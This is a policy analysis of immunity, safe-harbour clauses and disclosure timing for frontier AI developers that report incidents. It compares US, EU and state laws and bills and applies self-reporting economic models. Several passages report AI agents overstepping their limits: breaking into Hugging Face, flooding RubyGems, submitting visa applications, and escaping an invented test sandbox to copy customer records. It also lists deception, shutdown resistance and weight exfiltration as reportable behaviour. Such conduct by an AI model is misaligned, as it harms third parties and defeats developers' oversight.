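# Immunity for self-reported incidents at frontier AI developers, and the timing of disclosure

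## What it means to give immunity for a self-reported incident

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. US laws usually set the threshold at models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring these companies to report certain dangerous events involving their systems to an authority. A self-report is a company's disclosure to an authority of such an event or of its own breach of the law. Immunity for self-reports is a promise that the authority will not punish the company for what it disclosed. Used loosely, the word also covers a promise of lighter punishment.

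The reason for such a promise is that the developer usually knows more than the authority. When an AI system misbehaves inside a developer's own computers, the developer's engineers normally find out first, and nobody else may ever find out. There are exceptions, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and Hugging Face went public five days before OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a "major knowledge gap" between companies and governments, and adds that companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

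An authority that fines companies based on their own reports may therefore receive fewer reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine US safety-critical industries and found few that served both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine can deter the voluntary reports an industry learns from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view of voluntary information sharing in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which would be among the first to benefit from legal protection. Both arguments are about incentives and are not based on measurements of how AI developers behave.

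### Incidents, violations and the duty to report

An incident here means an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or escaped its developer's control. A violation is a breach of a legal duty. Either can happen without the other. An agent may escape its test environment even though the developer followed every rule, and a developer may fail to publish a required safety document without any incident occurring. If an incident broke no law, the developer faces no penalties, so immunity from them gives it nothing, but it still has to consider lawsuits and bad publicity.

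Legal definitions also leave out much of what a safety researcher would want to know. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm already done, while California's also includes some deceptive behaviour by a model that only raises the risk of catastrophe. These definitions mostly exclude near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI is similar, but if it is, most of the useful reports would be voluntary.

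Immunity can be useful even where reporting is mandatory, because a company that stays silent may not be caught. In an invented case, a developer tests a coding agent in an environment that should have no connection to the internet. On 3 March the agent finds a badly configured server, gets online and copies customer records from a freight company. An engineer sees this in the logs on 10 March. The law requires developers to isolate such tests properly, and the developer had skimped on this, so there is a violation as well as an incident. The authority would set a fine of $800,000, with $600,000 for the seriousness of the breach and $200,000 to take back what the developer saved by skimping. If the developer doesn't report the incident and this is later discovered, the fine rises by another $200,000.

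If an unreported incident has a one in twenty chance of coming out, silence costs the developer $50,000 on average (a twentieth of $1 million), while an honest report costs it $800,000. The fine for silence would have to rise from $200,000 to more than $15.2 million before reporting became cheaper. An authority can raise that fine, search harder, or make honest reports less expensive, as immunity does. This calculation leaves out reputation, conscience and the chance that an employee talks, all of which may push a real developer towards reporting.

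Vague reporting duties make silence even safer, because a company can argue that it never had to report. Wei and Heim describe how, when some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, companies kept quiet even if the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this gap then saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law and AI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the EU duty may be part of the reason.

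A government can require companies to report incidents and still treat those that report leniently. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports. But that person is often a pilot or an air traffic controller, and a company weighing a fine against its legal budget may respond differently from an employee.

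### Five grades of protection

Writers on AI policy often use the term "safe harbour" without specifying how much protection they mean. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for instance, recommends safe-harbour provisions and suggests either liability protections or "good faith" credits with the regulator. A company would value these two very differently. The freight-company case can be used to compare five grades of protection, starting with the weakest.

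**Confidentiality** means that the authority keeps the report out of public view but may act on it. For example, a US federal statute on cyber incidents, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, exempts reports to the national cybersecurity agency from freedom-of-information requests. In the invented case, the developer avoids bad publicity but still pays $800,000.

**Penalty reduction.** The authority takes a fixed share off the fine if the company meets stated conditions. The best-known scheme is the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If a company meets all nine conditions, EPA waives the entire part of the penalty that reflects the gravity of the violation. One condition, systematic discovery, requires the company to have found the violation through an audit or a compliance system. If a company meets every condition except that one, EPA reduces the gravity part by 75%. EPA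 may still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the law. The developer would pay $200,000 with the full reduction and $350,000 with the partial one.

One of the nine conditions would cause difficulty if applied to AI. According to the EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, the company must have found the violation voluntarily, not through legally required monitoring. Some AI proposals would require developers to run incident-detection systems. If legislators combined that requirement with the environmental condition, violations those systems found would not qualify for the reduction.

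**Use restriction.** The authority may not use the report against the company that filed it, but may use evidence it finds independently. The same cyber statute in the U.S. Code bars federal, state and local governments from bringing enforcement actions based on information obtained solely from the report, unless the regulator lets companies meet its own reporting requirement by filing under the statute. Under this kind of rule, the developer pays nothing as long as its report is the only proof. If the freight company hands over its own server logs, the authority can impose the full $800,000. Drafters also have to decide whether the authority may use the report as a lead to look for those logs.

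Congress wrote that statute for companies that someone else had attacked, and it allows federal agencies to use the reports to prosecute offences arising from the incident. A frontier developer whose own agent carried out the attack would be more exposed to prosecution, so the statute is a poor template unless legislators change it. A statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing gives less protection than any restriction on how the report can be used. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains such a statement, but the authority can still act on the facts in the report.

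Under **penalty immunity**, the authority promises not to punish the violation that the company reported, whatever other evidence turns up. The developer pays no fine even after the freight company produces its logs. The promise covers only what the report disclosed, so if investigators find that the developer also falsified its test records, they can fine it for that. Governments have rarely considered anything like this for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only one jurisdiction, India, that had deliberately separated incident reporting from penalties.

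**Immunity from private lawsuits.** The protections described so far apply only to action by the state. The freight company, which has lost, say, $3 million, can still sue. A legislator could take that right away, but an innocent company would then bear the loss, which makes this strongest grade of immunity also the hardest to defend. The U.S. Code provision is narrower. Nobody may sue a company for having submitted a report, and nobody may use the report, or documents that the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. A victim can still sue over the incident itself and demand the company's ordinary records.

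The table applies each grade to the invented case, assuming that the developer reports in time and meets every condition.

| Protection | Fine if the report is the only proof | Fine if the freight company's logs also prove the violation | Can the freight company sue over the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| Confidentiality | $800,000 | $800,000 | Yes, if it learns who was responsible |
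| Penalty reduction, full | $200,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Use restriction | $0 | $800,000 | Yes |
| Penalty immunity | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Penalty immunity plus immunity from private lawsuits | $0 | $0 | No |

The order is not strict. A developer that expects the victim to have good logs would prefer the penalty reduction to the use restriction, even though the use restriction seems stronger. AI agents that break into other companies' systems tend to leave traces there, but a model that deceives its developer during an internal test may leave no evidence outside the developer. A use restriction is therefore worth more for internal incidents.

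From here on, a safe-harbour clause means any clause that gives a self-reporting company penalty immunity, a use restriction or a fixed penalty reduction if the company meets stated conditions. The residual cost is what the company still loses by reporting under such a clause, through lawsuits, publicity, remaining penalties and delay to its products. In the invented case, the lawsuit alone could cost more than three times the fine the authority waived. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how fear of liability leads companies to suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence, and reports evidence of this from cyber insurance. If AI developers think the same way, a promise from the regulator alone may change little.

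### Other things called a safe harbour

The same phrase has at least three other uses in AI policy. One concerns outside researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want similar protection for auditors. Such protection may bring incidents to light, but it does not cover a developer that reports its own incidents.

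In another use, a company that follows an approved rulebook counts as complying with the law behind it. The EU's Code of Practice is milder. A developer can sign and follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and the European Commission has offered signatories "increased trust", as the Institute for Law and AI explains. A developer can get this benefit by following the code in general, even if it has never disclosed an incident.

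"Safe harbour" can also mean a general shield against liability that protects a developer whether or not it reported anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the term in this sense when it discusses a blueprint under which developers would be liable for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". Someone can oppose such a shield and still favour leniency for companies that come forward, so the meaning of the term in quotations for or against "safe harbours" needs checking before they count as evidence on self-reports.

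### When a company reports

Safe-harbour clauses nearly always limit the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. Sidhu and colleagues give the limits in Article 73 of the EU AI Act as 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm, and in California as 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EPA's policy a company has 21 days. According to the EHS Daily Advisor, that period starts once any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for suspecting a violation, so a company cannot wait for its lawyers to finish a review and call that the day of discovery. The authority still has to establish what that person knew and when.

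The cut-off is the event after which a self-report no longer qualifies for protection. It may be the opening of an investigation, an inspection notice or a lawsuit. EPA requires a company to discover and disclose the violation independently of the government and any third-party plaintiff. Without a cut-off, a company could stay silent until investigators arrived and still receive protection for reporting.

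Both limits let a company choose whether and when to report, and an enforcement campaign can affect that choice. A campaign is a limited period in which an authority inspects or prosecutes more intensively than usual. This raises the detection rate, which is the chance per week or month that the authority finds an unreported violation by itself. Suppose the invented developer has 21 days from 10 March to report, with an inspection notice as the cut-off, and at first plans to say nothing. On 12 March the authority announces that it will inspect every developer's test environments from 1 April. The developer now has good reason to report, but it can wait until 31 March without breaking any condition. Until it reports, the freight company does not know that its records are gone, and other developers may be running the same badly configured server.

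Immunity raises two questions. The first is whether it makes frontier developers disclose incidents and violations they would otherwise have kept secret. The second is whether a developer that sees enforcement coming can choose the most convenient moment to report. The answer to one affects how to read the evidence on the other. If an authority introduces a safe-harbour clause and a campaign in the same year and the number of reports doubles, the increase may come from the campaign, and some of it may consist of reports that companies had been holding back.

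No single kind of evidence can settle this. Legal texts show what an authority has promised, but not whether anyone believes it. Economic models can show when a company gains more by reporting than by waiting, but they rely on assumptions about fines and detection that need checking. Experiments can isolate the effect of a promise, but usually on people with much less at stake than a frontier developer. Records from aviation, tax or environmental law show how real reporters behave when they face real penalties, but a design that works in one industry does not always work in another, even a closely related one. NASA's confidential reporting system for US aviation has collected more than two million reports, but when NASA ran a similar one for the railways, only 23 of about 800 companies took part, according to Wei and Heim. The AI disclosures of 2026 come from the relevant companies, but they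 are few and include only the incidents that somebody made public.

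## What laws and bills on frontier AI offer a developer that reports

California, New York and the European Union all require frontier developers to report certain incidents, but none promises to spare a developer from penalties for reporting. The most they offer is confidential handling of the report. In the U.S. Congress, the House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would go further by restricting what governments and courts may do with a report. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, and Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) address some of the same issues. The table compares the laws with the three bills as introduced.

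| Text | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Reporting clock | Maximum penalty for silence | Protection for the reporter | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (law) | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Harm from a catastrophic risk; weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Exemption from public-records requests | Not applicable |
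| New York RAISE Act (law, from 2027) | Large frontier developers, to a state office | Much as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None against penalties | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (law) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Confidential handling; under the Code, a report is no admission of wrongdoing | Not applicable |
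| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates, to the Secretary | Evasion of control, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days, less if the risk is imminent | $2 million per day | Use restriction and confidentiality | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers, to an Under Secretary of Commerce | Weight theft, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per day | Restricted access to the report | Not applicable |
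| Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | Anyone who wishes to, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Events that materially increase a safety or security risk | None | None | Confidentiality | Not applicable |

"Not applicable" means that the text gives no protection from punishment that a cut-off could end.

### The laws already passed

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it is arguable whether the attack on Hugging Face was reportable. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, which is the weakest of the five grades of protection. The Office may pass a report to other state agencies or to the federal government,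 and nothing stops California's Attorney General from using it against the company that filed it.

That matters because SB 53 also penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. Suppose the developer in the freight-company case had promised in its framework to isolate its tests. Its incident report would then be evidence that it broke that promise, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. If it stayed silent and the state found out, it would face up to $1 million for the broken promise and another $1 million for not reporting. With a one in twenty chance of discovery, silence would cost at most $100,000 on average, a tenth of what reporting could cost. The Attorney General may well ask for less than the maximum, or seek no penalty from a developer that reports, but the statute doesn't promise either.

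New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Developers have much less time to choose when to report than they do in California, but the act offers no leniency for reporting quickly. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. If auditors can see a developer's logs, they may find incidents that the developer never reported, which would raise the detection rate without any change in the fines.

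In the EU, a developer can fall under two different reporting duties. Article 73 of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The developer of a large general-purpose model falls under Article 55, which applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. Article 55 only requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice fills in the days for developers that sign it:

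- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The AI Act comes closest to rewarding self-reports in Article 99, which covers fines on most companies. Authorities setting these fines must consider how they learned of the infringement, and in particular whether the company notified them. Article 101, which covers fines on developers of general-purpose models, does not include this factor. It requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and commitments the developer made under the Code. A frontier developer's lawyers could argue that proportionality calls for a smaller fine after an honest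 report, but the reduction would be at the Commission's discretion, so a company deciding whether to report could not rely on it.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act, clause by clause

Representative Nathaniel Moran's June 2026 bill would bind nobody at first. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set thresholds, based on capabilities or other criteria, and to designate the developers and models that exceed them. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could also qualify.

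A developer would have to report a model that tries to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or obtain access it should not have. It would also have to report theft of model weights, attempts by a model to copy its weights out, and capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Evidence that a model can, unprompted, substantially speed up AI research would also have to be reported if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety. Much of this involves no violation of any law, and some of it does not even involve an incident.

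This clause requires a developer to report a near miss only if luck prevented the harm, for example because a user lacked the skill to exploit what the model offered, and not if the developer's own safeguards stopped the event. The bill also excludes behaviour that testers deliberately provoked in a model not in production use, unless the behaviour indicates how the model would act in deployment. This exclusion would not cover the agent's behaviour in the freight-company case, because nobody designed the test to make the agent go online.

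**The deadline** is seven days from when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. The Secretary may shorten it and must require faster reports where serious harm is imminent or ongoing. A developer can file before it has all the facts and supplement the report later, so an unfinished internal review is a weaker excuse for reporting late. The developer must also include the date, or approximate period, when it discovered the matter.

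**The bar on using reports** has two parts. The first protects the report and any material the developer created solely to prepare it. Nobody may use these documents against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or demand them in discovery, so the freight company's lawyers are as restricted as the government's. The second protects the information the developer submitted, which no federal, state or local government may use to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

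This is a use restriction. Moran's bill names criminal cases among those in which the report cannot be used, and it lacks the exception for prosecutions found in the federal statute on cyber incidents in Title 6 of the U.S. Code.

The word "solely" limits the first part to material created only for the report. Server logs predate the report, so they stay open to discovery. An engineering review that the developer also uses to fix the fault is open to discovery too. A cautious legal department might respond by keeping two sets of documents, or by discouraging engineers from writing down what went wrong.

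There are three exceptions. One lets agencies use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The risk need not be urgent, and the exception is hard to reconcile with the bar on regulating. If Commerce reads a report and tells the developer to stop a training run, the developer could argue that the order is prohibited regulation, while the government could defend it as permitted prevention.

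Another exception lets the government use the report to check and enforce compliance with the reporting duty itself, so a late report can be used against the developer that filed it.

The remaining exception preserves liability for the underlying conduct where someone can establish it from information "obtained independently of the report". This exception determines how much the protection is worth, but it is ambiguous in the situation that will come up most often. Say the developer files on 17 March, and an official reads the report and then telephones the freight company for its logs. The developer would argue that the government used the report to build a case, which the bill forbids. The government would answer that the logs already existed and could have proved the violation without the report. The bill's phrase "can be established" favors the government, but a court might read it differently.

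Moran's bill does not say whether the government or the developer must prove where evidence came from. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who compel a witness to testify must later prove that their evidence against the witness came from a wholly independent source. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so this rule would not automatically apply to them. If courts put the burden on the government, an early and detailed report would cast doubt on the independence of nearly everything investigators collected afterwards. Developers would then have good reason to report quickly and include as much as possible. If the developer had to prove that the evidence came from its report, the protection would be much weaker.

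The restriction also covers only reports "submitted under this section", and the bill does not displace state reporting laws. A developer that files with Commerce on day seven may still have to report the same facts to California by day 15, and California's Attorney General could probably treat that second report as an independent source. State data-breach laws might also force the developer to write to the freight company whose customer records the agent copied, and the restriction would not cover that letter. Unless Congress extends the restriction to disclosures made under these parallel duties, the developer is only as protected as the least protected disclosure it has to make.

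The bill also offers only limited confidentiality. It exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests, but the Secretary must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or ongoing and within 30 days otherwise. A developer worried about publicity would have to trust all ten offices to keep the report private.

### What a late report would gain

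The bill has no cut-off and does not expressly make its protection depend on filing on time. A government lawyer could argue that a late report is not "submitted under this section", but the plainer reading is that late reports receive the same protection as punctual ones. The developer would still face a penalty for filing late.

In the freight-company case, the seven days run from 10 March to 17 March. Suppose the developer files on 31 March. If its report is the only proof of the underlying violation, nobody can impose the $800,000 fine for that violation. Filing also stops the daily penalties from growing. But the report is 14 days late, and at up to $2 million a day, the penalty could reach $28 million. The report itself contains the date of discovery, and the exception for enforcing the duty lets the Secretary use that date to show that the developer filed late.

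Keeping quiet would cost the developer less, on average, than filing on 31 March if the authority had a one in twenty chance of finding out. If it found out on 25 June, 100 days after the deadline, the maximum penalty would be $200.8 million, and a twentieth of that is about $10 million. Filing on 31 March is cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeds about 14%.

These are maximum penalties, and the actual ones would probably be much lower. The Secretary must consider good-faith efforts to comply and could impose a very small penalty on a late reporter. If developers that came forward voluntarily after the deadline paid a fifth of the maximum, the penalty for reporting on 31 March would fall to $5.6 million, and reporting would again be the better option. However, developers would have to trust in the discount before they report, and the bill leaves it to the Secretary's discretion in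 each case. Daily penalties push developers to meet the deadline, but they also make reporting more expensive every day for developers that have already missed it. A written promise of lower penalties would make the most difference to them.

The missing cut-off matters less than it might seem because filing does not protect evidence that investigators obtained independently. If they serve a subpoena on 12 March, the developer can still file by 17 March and keep the report itself out of court, but not the evidence they already hold. Protection therefore shrinks with each fact that others learn, whereas a conventional cut-off would end it all at once. A developer that expects the freight company to notice the intrusion gains from filing before it does.

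A developer that intends to obey the law can delay its report by seven days at most. An inspection campaign announced for the following month gives it no lawful reason to wait longer. The start of the seven days is easier to manipulate, because a company can put off "reasonably believing" that an incident has occurred by limiting what it asks its engineers.

### Two bills that protect the reporter less

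Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, is a far larger bill, with audits, licensed verification bodies and emergency powers. It also covers more incidents than California's law. Loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt, and so does unauthorised access to model weights. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred.

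The bill gives little protection to a developer that reports. The Under Secretary must limit access to incident reports to staff with a specific need to know. The bill expressly exempts verification bodies' assessments from freedom-of-information requests, but not incident reports, so a developer would have to rely on general exceptions, such as those for trade secrets. State attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports, and those who do can also sue developers for violations of the same section. If death or serious injury is imminent, the developer must report to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Nothing in the bill restricts how recipients with the power to punish the developer use its report.

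The bill gives verification bodies generous immunity, but it gives nothing comparable to a developer that reports its own incident. If a licensed body assesses a model that later causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue that body except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

A report could expose a developer to more than fines. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend development or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional suspension could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. For the largest developers, the Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment after an incident. A developer that has just lost control of a model might worry much more about a 45-day halt than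 about a penalty of $1 million a day. Immunity from penalties would not remove that worry, and it shouldn't if the model really is that dangerous. But the developers with the most alarming incidents would therefore have the strongest reasons not to report them.

The FRONTIER Act requires a report to give the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, though the Under Secretary could add that by regulation. Without the discovery date, an official would have to investigate to find out whether a report was late. Moran's line on the date of discovery is therefore worth copying for anyone who wants to enforce a reporting deadline.

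Obernolte's bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers to report AI incidents. It is debatable to what extent "new" covers the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. If it covers them, a developer would report once instead of several times, which would prevent leaks between parallel reports. But if Congress passed both House bills, a developer would have to send Commerce two reports with different deadlines, and the use restriction would apply to only one of them.

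Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would let companies, researchers and civil society groups voluntarily report confirmed or suspected incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including events that only raised the risk of harm. The Institute would keep reports out of public-records requests, anonymise those affected before adding an incident to a public database, and consult the developer before publishing a safety incident. Reporting would not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege. Because the provisions on these reports neither require companies to report nor bar enforcement against those that do, the database would depend on outsiders and on companies that see little risk in reporting.

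The same bill also offers a different kind of leniency, a right to cure. Providers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release or face a penalty of at least $100,000 per day. Before taking a provider to court, the Attorney General would have to notify it and allow seven days for it to withdraw the model and grant access. A provider that had not given access could therefore wait for the notice before complying. The right to cure may be fair to companies that made an honest mistake, but it rewards compliance after detection and gives a provider no additional benefit for coming forward unprompted.

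All three bills will lapse if they have not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted in November 2026 that the Trump administration had announced no mandatory reporting requirements and that Democrats would take control of both chambers in January.

### What the White House asked of agencies in November 2026

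Meanwhile, the executive branch has sent developers mixed signals. On 15 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out liability exemptions for AI companies. He told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). At the end of that month President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton.

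*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The Force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it did not specify the consequences.

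On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while companies train or evaluate AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, and a near miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. These definitions are broader than Moran's bill in that a near miss counts even if the developer's safeguards worked. They are narrower in that the agencies treat an action as instructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it with hidden instructions. The practices include reporting, but because they are voluntary, they create no liability from which a developer could need immunity.

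On 12 November, the Force met at the White House and discussed limiting legal liability. Accounts conflict on who would benefit. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relayed a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official. According to that report, the Force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. The official added that the standards agencies had used might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing information. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, also understood the relief to cover AI companies whose own models carry out attacks.

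Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that agencies should hold back from enforcement against companies that suffer attacks because AI overwhelmed their defences. This relief is for victims, which a quoted passage describes as "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", rather than for developers. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story published by CNA, cites a statement from an administration spokesperson. It reports that the task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and, separately, ways for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

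The victims' version has better support, because it rests on quoted words and an attributable statement, while the Bloomberg version relies on one anonymous official. If the victims' version is right, the relief in the freight-company case would go to the freight company, and the developer would get nothing directly. But a freight company that no longer fears a fine for weak security is more likely to tell the authorities about a break-in, which makes the developer's silence more likely to be discovered. Relief for victims could therefore encourage developers to report, even if developers get no immunity.

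Under either version, the request is not binding. The Force is a group of advisers, and it encouraged agencies to hold back but did not order them to. An agency that agreed could still change its mind, and a developer would have no rule to cite in court for protection. State attorneys general, who enforce California's law, and private plaintiffs could still act. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the Force and attended the meeting, so the FTC might follow its advice. But Shorouk News also reports that only weeks earlier the FTC had taken steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety.

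An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, shields companies that monitor their systems and voluntarily share information about digital threats. IBTimes UK reported that it was also due to lapse, in early December 2026, after a short extension in September. The law can help a developer that wants to warn others about a vulnerability, but it was not written for a developer admitting that its own agent exploited that vulnerability.

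### Enforcement dates that developers can foresee

Statutes and formal commitments come with dates, so a developer knows well in advance when the pressure to report will increase. Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026 (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed further dated targets with the administration on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These targets are voluntary, but an outside auditor may find things that a company has not reported.

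| Date | What begins or changes | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California's reporting duty and penalties | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Yes |
| 31 December 2026 | Accord companies to have an internal team and an external auditor for model safety | No |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Accord companies to have minimum standards for internal controls and a board committee's review of compliance | No |
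| 2 August 2027 | EU duties extend to general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 | Yes |
| Mid-November 2027 | End of the 12-month liability relief, for any agency that adopted it at once and does not extend it | No |
| 2028 | Independent audits in Illinois | Yes |

The dates create different incentives. New penalties and audits make silence riskier from a known date, so a developer with an old, unreported incident has a reason to disclose shortly before then. The end of a relief period has a similar effect, because a developer must report before it to get the benefit but gains nothing from reporting early. A new reporting duty can also tempt a developer to decide that it discovered an incident before the duty took effect. A developer that discovers an incident on 20 December 2026 has until 4 January 2027 to tell California. New York's law takes effect between those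 dates, and the developer's lawyers could argue that the law's 72-hour duty does not apply to an incident the developer already knew about in December.

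## Models of whether a firm reports

Economists have modelled self-reporting since at least the 1980s, mostly with polluting factories in mind. In their models, a firm compares what it would lose by reporting a violation with what it can expect to lose by keeping quiet. The models show which amounts matter and how they interact, but they cannot supply those amounts for a frontier developer.

### The reporting condition

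The choice depends on five quantities:

- *r* is the fine after a self-report, which is zero under penalty immunity.
- *k* is the rest of the residual cost, such as lawsuits, publicity and delay.
- *s* is the fine if the authority discovers a violation that the firm kept quiet about.
- *m* is everything else that discovery would cost the firm, including lawsuits and the embarrassment of a cover-up.
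- *p* is the probability that an unreported violation comes to light.

A firm that cares only about money reports if

*r* + *k* ≤ *p* × (*s* + *m*)

Where the law requires a report, *s* covers both the original violation and the failure to report it. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, modelled a firm subject to a pollution standard and a reporting duty that the authority could enforce only imperfectly.

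The earlier calculation for the freight-company case included only fines. The $3 million lawsuit belongs on both sides of the condition, because the freight company can sue however it learns of the intrusion. Without any protection, reporting costs the developer $3.8 million and silence costs it $200,000 on average (a twentieth of $4 million). Penalty immunity lowers the cost of reporting to $3 million, still fifteen times the cost of silence. Immunity would make reporting cheaper than silence only if the probability of discovery exceeded 75%.

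Adding confidentiality would change the result. Suppose the authority keeps the report secret from the freight company, which still has a one in twenty chance of finding out by itself. With penalty immunity as well, reporting costs $150,000 on average, slightly less than staying silent. Confidentiality is the weakest of the five grades of protection on its own, but in this case immunity makes reporting less expensive than silence only when combined with it. However, the freight company would probably never learn that someone copied its customers' records.

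### Rewarding reports without weakening deterrence

The standard model is from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They begin with people who can each gain from an act that harms others. The authority examines a random share *p* of them and fines each guilty person *s*, so a person commits the act only if the gain is at least the expected fine, *ps*.

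Kaplow and Shavell then let people confess, pay a smaller fine *r*, and avoid examination. If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, or just below it, everyone who commits the act confesses, because *r* is no more than the fine they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. Deterrence stays the same because the expected fine for committing the act hasn't changed, but the authority no longer has to examine the people who confessed.

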